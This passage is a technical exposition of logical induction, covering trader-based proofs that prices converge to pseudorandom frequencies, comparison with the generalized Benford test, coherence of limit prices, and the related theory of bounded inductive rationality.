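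The proof therefore limits the trader to one open share in total, which may combine fractions of different shares. On day n, the trader checks whether each earlier sentence has settled, using up to n steps per sentence. If a check does not finish, the trader treats that bet as open.

Let S be the total number of shares bought so far. Once S is large enough:

- The true sentences account for at least (p − ε/4) · S of these shares.
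- At most one share is open, so counting open shares as worthless reduces the value of the holdings by at most $1.
- The shares cost at most (p − ε/2) · S dollars in total.

The trader is therefore ahead by at least (ε/4) · S − 1 dollars in every remaining assignment. With ε = 0.04 and 10,000 shares, this minimum is $99.

S also grows without limit. Every sentence is decidable, so the trader's open bets eventually settle, and by assumption the price will fall below p − ε again after that. The trader then exploits the market, which is impossible for a logical inductor, so the price cannot keep falling below p − ε.

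Limiting the open bets also controls the bias towards quickly settled sentences, which the Benford learner's stopping rule was designed to prevent. At most one of the shares the trader has bought is missing from its results, so the bias can affect only one share.

### The earlier work on delays

Garrabrant and colleagues had used the same remedy a few months earlier in EvOp, their algorithm for unbounded delays. They had also explained why simpler remedies fail.

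One approach is to choose the forecaster with the lowest total error. This fails in an example of repeated coin flips because of a gambler who always predicts heads. If a second gambler always predicts tails, no forecaster can keep its average error close to that of the better gambler. If the forecaster assigns heads a probability of at most 0.5 and the coin lands heads, the first gambler moves ahead by at least 15% of the largest possible total error. If the forecaster assigns heads a higher probability, the second gambler can move ahead in the same way when the coin lands tails. Since the flips are unpredictable, one of the gamblers moves ahead like this infinitely often.

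Another remedy is to weight later predictions less, so that each flip counts about equally. But weights that work for this coin fail if the k-th flip appears 10^(10^k) times. Garrabrant and colleagues call tailoring the weights to each case "tantamount to hardcoding the optimal forecaster".

Their theorem about EvOp assumes random outcomes. To apply it to mathematics, they needed a definition of sequences that look random to programs with limited time, and they knew of no satisfactory one. The weightings in *Logical Induction* supply a definition in the style of von Mises, in which a sequence must have the same frequency in every part that an allowed rule can select.

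*Logical Induction* also has a mathematical version of the repeated coin. The sentences come in blocks of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, and every sentence in a block claims that the same remote digit of π is even. The share of true sentences keeps swinging as the blocks grow, so the sequence is not pseudorandom under the definition above.

A more general theorem covers this case by using only "patient" weightings, which limit the total weight on the sentences between day n and some later day f(n) so that results have time to arrive. If every sentence costs 45 cents and half are true, a trader can buy one share per block and make an average of 5 cents per share.

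### The price of a first digit

Now let θₙ be "3↑ⁿ3 begins with a 1". These sentences are decidable and quick to write down. If they are pseudorandom with frequency log10(2), the price of θₙ on day n converges to 30.1 cents. This assumption combines the frequency and no-shortcut assumptions, and nobody has proved it. In a similar example from Garrabrant and colleagues, the price of "this digit of π is a 7" approaches 10 cents for digits at extremely remote positions, also under an unproved assumption.

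The assumption also requires that the prices contain no useful information about the digits. If the theorem prover were fast enough to always settle θₙ by day n, the prices would approach 0 and 1, and a weighting could select the sentences with high prices, nearly all of which would be true. So the theorem prover has to be slow, for the same reason that the Benford test limits T(N).

A logical inductor's prices on day n for the nine possible first digits of 3↑ⁿ3 must also approach a total of $1 as n grows. Exactly one of the nine sentences "3↑ⁿ3 begins with a 1" to "3↑ⁿ3 begins with a 9" is true. If their prices add up to $1.10, a trader can sell one share of each and will have to pay out exactly $1, whichever digit is correct. The original Benford test has no such requirement because it scores only the digit 1.

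### Comparison with the generalized Benford test

| | Generalized Benford test | Pseudorandom-frequency theorem |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Answer | one probability for each sentence | the price of θₙ on day n, which may change later |
| Selection rules | programs that see only the sentence's number | weightings that may also depend on the prices |
| Time for selection | T(N) steps | polynomial in n |
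| Share of true sentences | must approach p at a fixed minimum rate | may approach p at any rate |
| Undecidable sentences | excluded | excluded |
| Guarantee | convergence, with no rate | convergence, with no rate |

The selection rules have to depend on the prices because the trader buys only when the price is low. If true sentences were rarer on those days, the trader would not profit.

The theorem does not show that a logical inductor passes the generalized test as Garrabrant first defined it. A predictor could answer N with the price of φ_N on day N, and another version of the theorem covers patterns scattered through a longer list. But the test includes patterns that take T(N) steps to recognise, and T(N) may grow faster than any polynomial. Giving the traders more time would cover these patterns, but computing the market's prices would then take longer too. The test allows a predictor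 only about N⁴ · log T(N) times as many steps as the programs it simulates. Garrabrant and colleagues did not design their algorithm for speed, and they leave its running time unspecified.

### How long wrong prices can last

The trader's bets on the sentences about 3↑ⁿ3 settle quickly for n = 1 and n = 2, but a full share bought at n = 3 stays open until the theorem prover has worked out the first digit of 3↑³3. At an average profit of 4 cents per bet, the trader needs 25 settled bets to make a dollar, so a wrong price could persist for an unimaginably long time.

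Garrabrant and colleagues also prove that a market remains a logical inductor if we change its prices on finitely many days. For example, we could set every price to zero for the first billion days.

They prove that no computable rule can give the time a logical inductor needs to price each theorem close to $1. Suppose some rule gave, for every sentence, a day after which its price must be above 99 cents if it is provable, and similar deadlines for 99.9 cents and every other level below $1. We could then determine whether any sentence is provable by searching for a proof while watching its price. If the price was too low after one of the deadlines, no proof could exist. This would always give an answer, because the price of an unprovable sentence converges to a value below $1. But no program can determine provability for every sentence.

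This result does not rule out a useful rate for particular sequences. Still, according to *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), the theory gives no effective estimates of how much computation a reasoner will need for various tasks.

### Convergence and coherence

The 2015 paper on the Benford test ended by asking whether a predictor that passes the generalized test could also converge on every sentence, and whether its limits could be coherent. Logical inductors come close to having all three properties.

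First, the price of every sentence converges. Suppose the price of the continuum hypothesis (CH) kept moving between 30 and 50 cents. A trader could buy a share at 30 cents, sell it at 50 and repeat this forever, without ever holding more than one share. Its profit would grow by 20 cents each time, so the price cannot keep moving in this way.

The limits are also coherent. Suppose the price of CH settled at 40 cents and the price of "not CH" at 50 cents. A trader could then buy one share of each every day for 90 cents. Exactly one of the two sentences is true in every remaining assignment, so the pair is worth $1, even though no proof will ever settle either sentence. The trader would gain 10 cents a day, so a logical inductor's prices cannot settle at these values.

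The 2015 questions define convergence differently, using a sentence ψ with more and more double negations in front of it. These sentences all have the same truth value, so a trader can buy the cheaper of two and sell the other without risk. The price on day n of ψ with n double negations therefore approaches the same limit as the price of ψ.

So a single system can learn the frequencies of pseudorandom sequences and also assign every sentence probabilities that converge to coherent limits. MIRI had found it difficult to combine its separate algorithms for learning frequencies and logical relations. In a logical inductor, traders that exploit frequencies and traders that exploit logical relations bet in the same market. These theorems do not answer the exact 2015 questions, because those require a predictor to pass the generalized test within its time limit.

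The theorems on frequencies cover only decidable sentences, so they also leave open whether logical inductors pass the Benford test with gaps. If the trader in the proof bought a full share of an undecidable sentence, the bet would stay open forever and the trader could never buy again. Similarly, one undecidable sentence stops the Benford learner's count.

Some of the examples with gaps are easier. The sentence "3↑ⁿ3 begins with a 1" is equivalent to the disjunction of "3↑ⁿ3 begins with a 1, and CH is true" and "3↑ⁿ3 begins with a 1, and CH is false". At most one of these can be true, so the sum of their prices must approach 30.1 cents if the first digits are pseudorandom. Each price therefore ends up between 0 and about 30.1 cents, which is the interval that the test with gaps requires. This argument works only because the combined sentences have a simple relation to a decidable one.

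### Choosing bets without setting prices

*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) still requires sensible bets on unpredictable digits, but it does not require a probability for every sentence. Its agents repeatedly choose between options and learn the reward of the option they chose.

In one example, an agent chooses in each round t between a known amount xₜ and a bet on the binary digit of π at position 2ᵗ. The bet pays 1 if the digit is 1 and 0 if it is 0. If the agent cannot predict these digits better than chance, it should take the bet when xₜ is below 1/2 and the known amount when xₜ is above 1/2.

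In each round, the agent also estimates its reward. It considers many hypotheses, which are programs that recommend an option and promise a reward. Oesterheld and colleagues set two conditions:

- In the long run, the agent's average estimate must not exceed its average reward.
- If a hypothesis promises more than the agent's estimate infinitely often, the agent must keep testing it by following its advice. The total reward from these tests must fall further and further short of what the hypothesis promised, without limit.

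One hypothesis always recommends the known amount and promises exactly xₜ. This promise is always accurate, so from some round onwards the agent's estimate must be at least xₜ. Another hypothesis always recommends the digit and promises 0.49. If the digits are unpredictable, it earns 0.5 per test on average, so the agent's estimate must eventually be at least 0.49. Further hypotheses promise 0.499, 0.4999 and so on. The agent's estimates must therefore approach at least the larger of xₜ and 1/2, and by the first condition its average reward must keep up with them. This requires the agent to choose the better option in almost every round.

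More generally, Oesterheld and colleagues prove that if an option's rewards look random to the agent, the agent's average reward will be at least that option's mean. In the Benford test, suppose an agent repeatedly chooses between 25 cents and a bet that pays $1 if 3↑ⁿ3 begins with a 1. If the digits look random to the agent, it must earn at least 30.1 cents on average. But it may take the 25 cents whenever n is a power of 2, because these rounds are too rare to affect the average. The agent must also learn each reward before its next choice, so something in its environment would have to compute the digits of 3↑ⁿ3.

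Except in trivial cases, an agent that considers every hypothesis within a given time bound cannot run within that bound, although it can come as close to the bound as we like. Oesterheld and colleagues conjecture that logical inductors with some added randomness could be used to build such agents. They leave open whether a modified criterion could also imply the coherence that logical inductors have.
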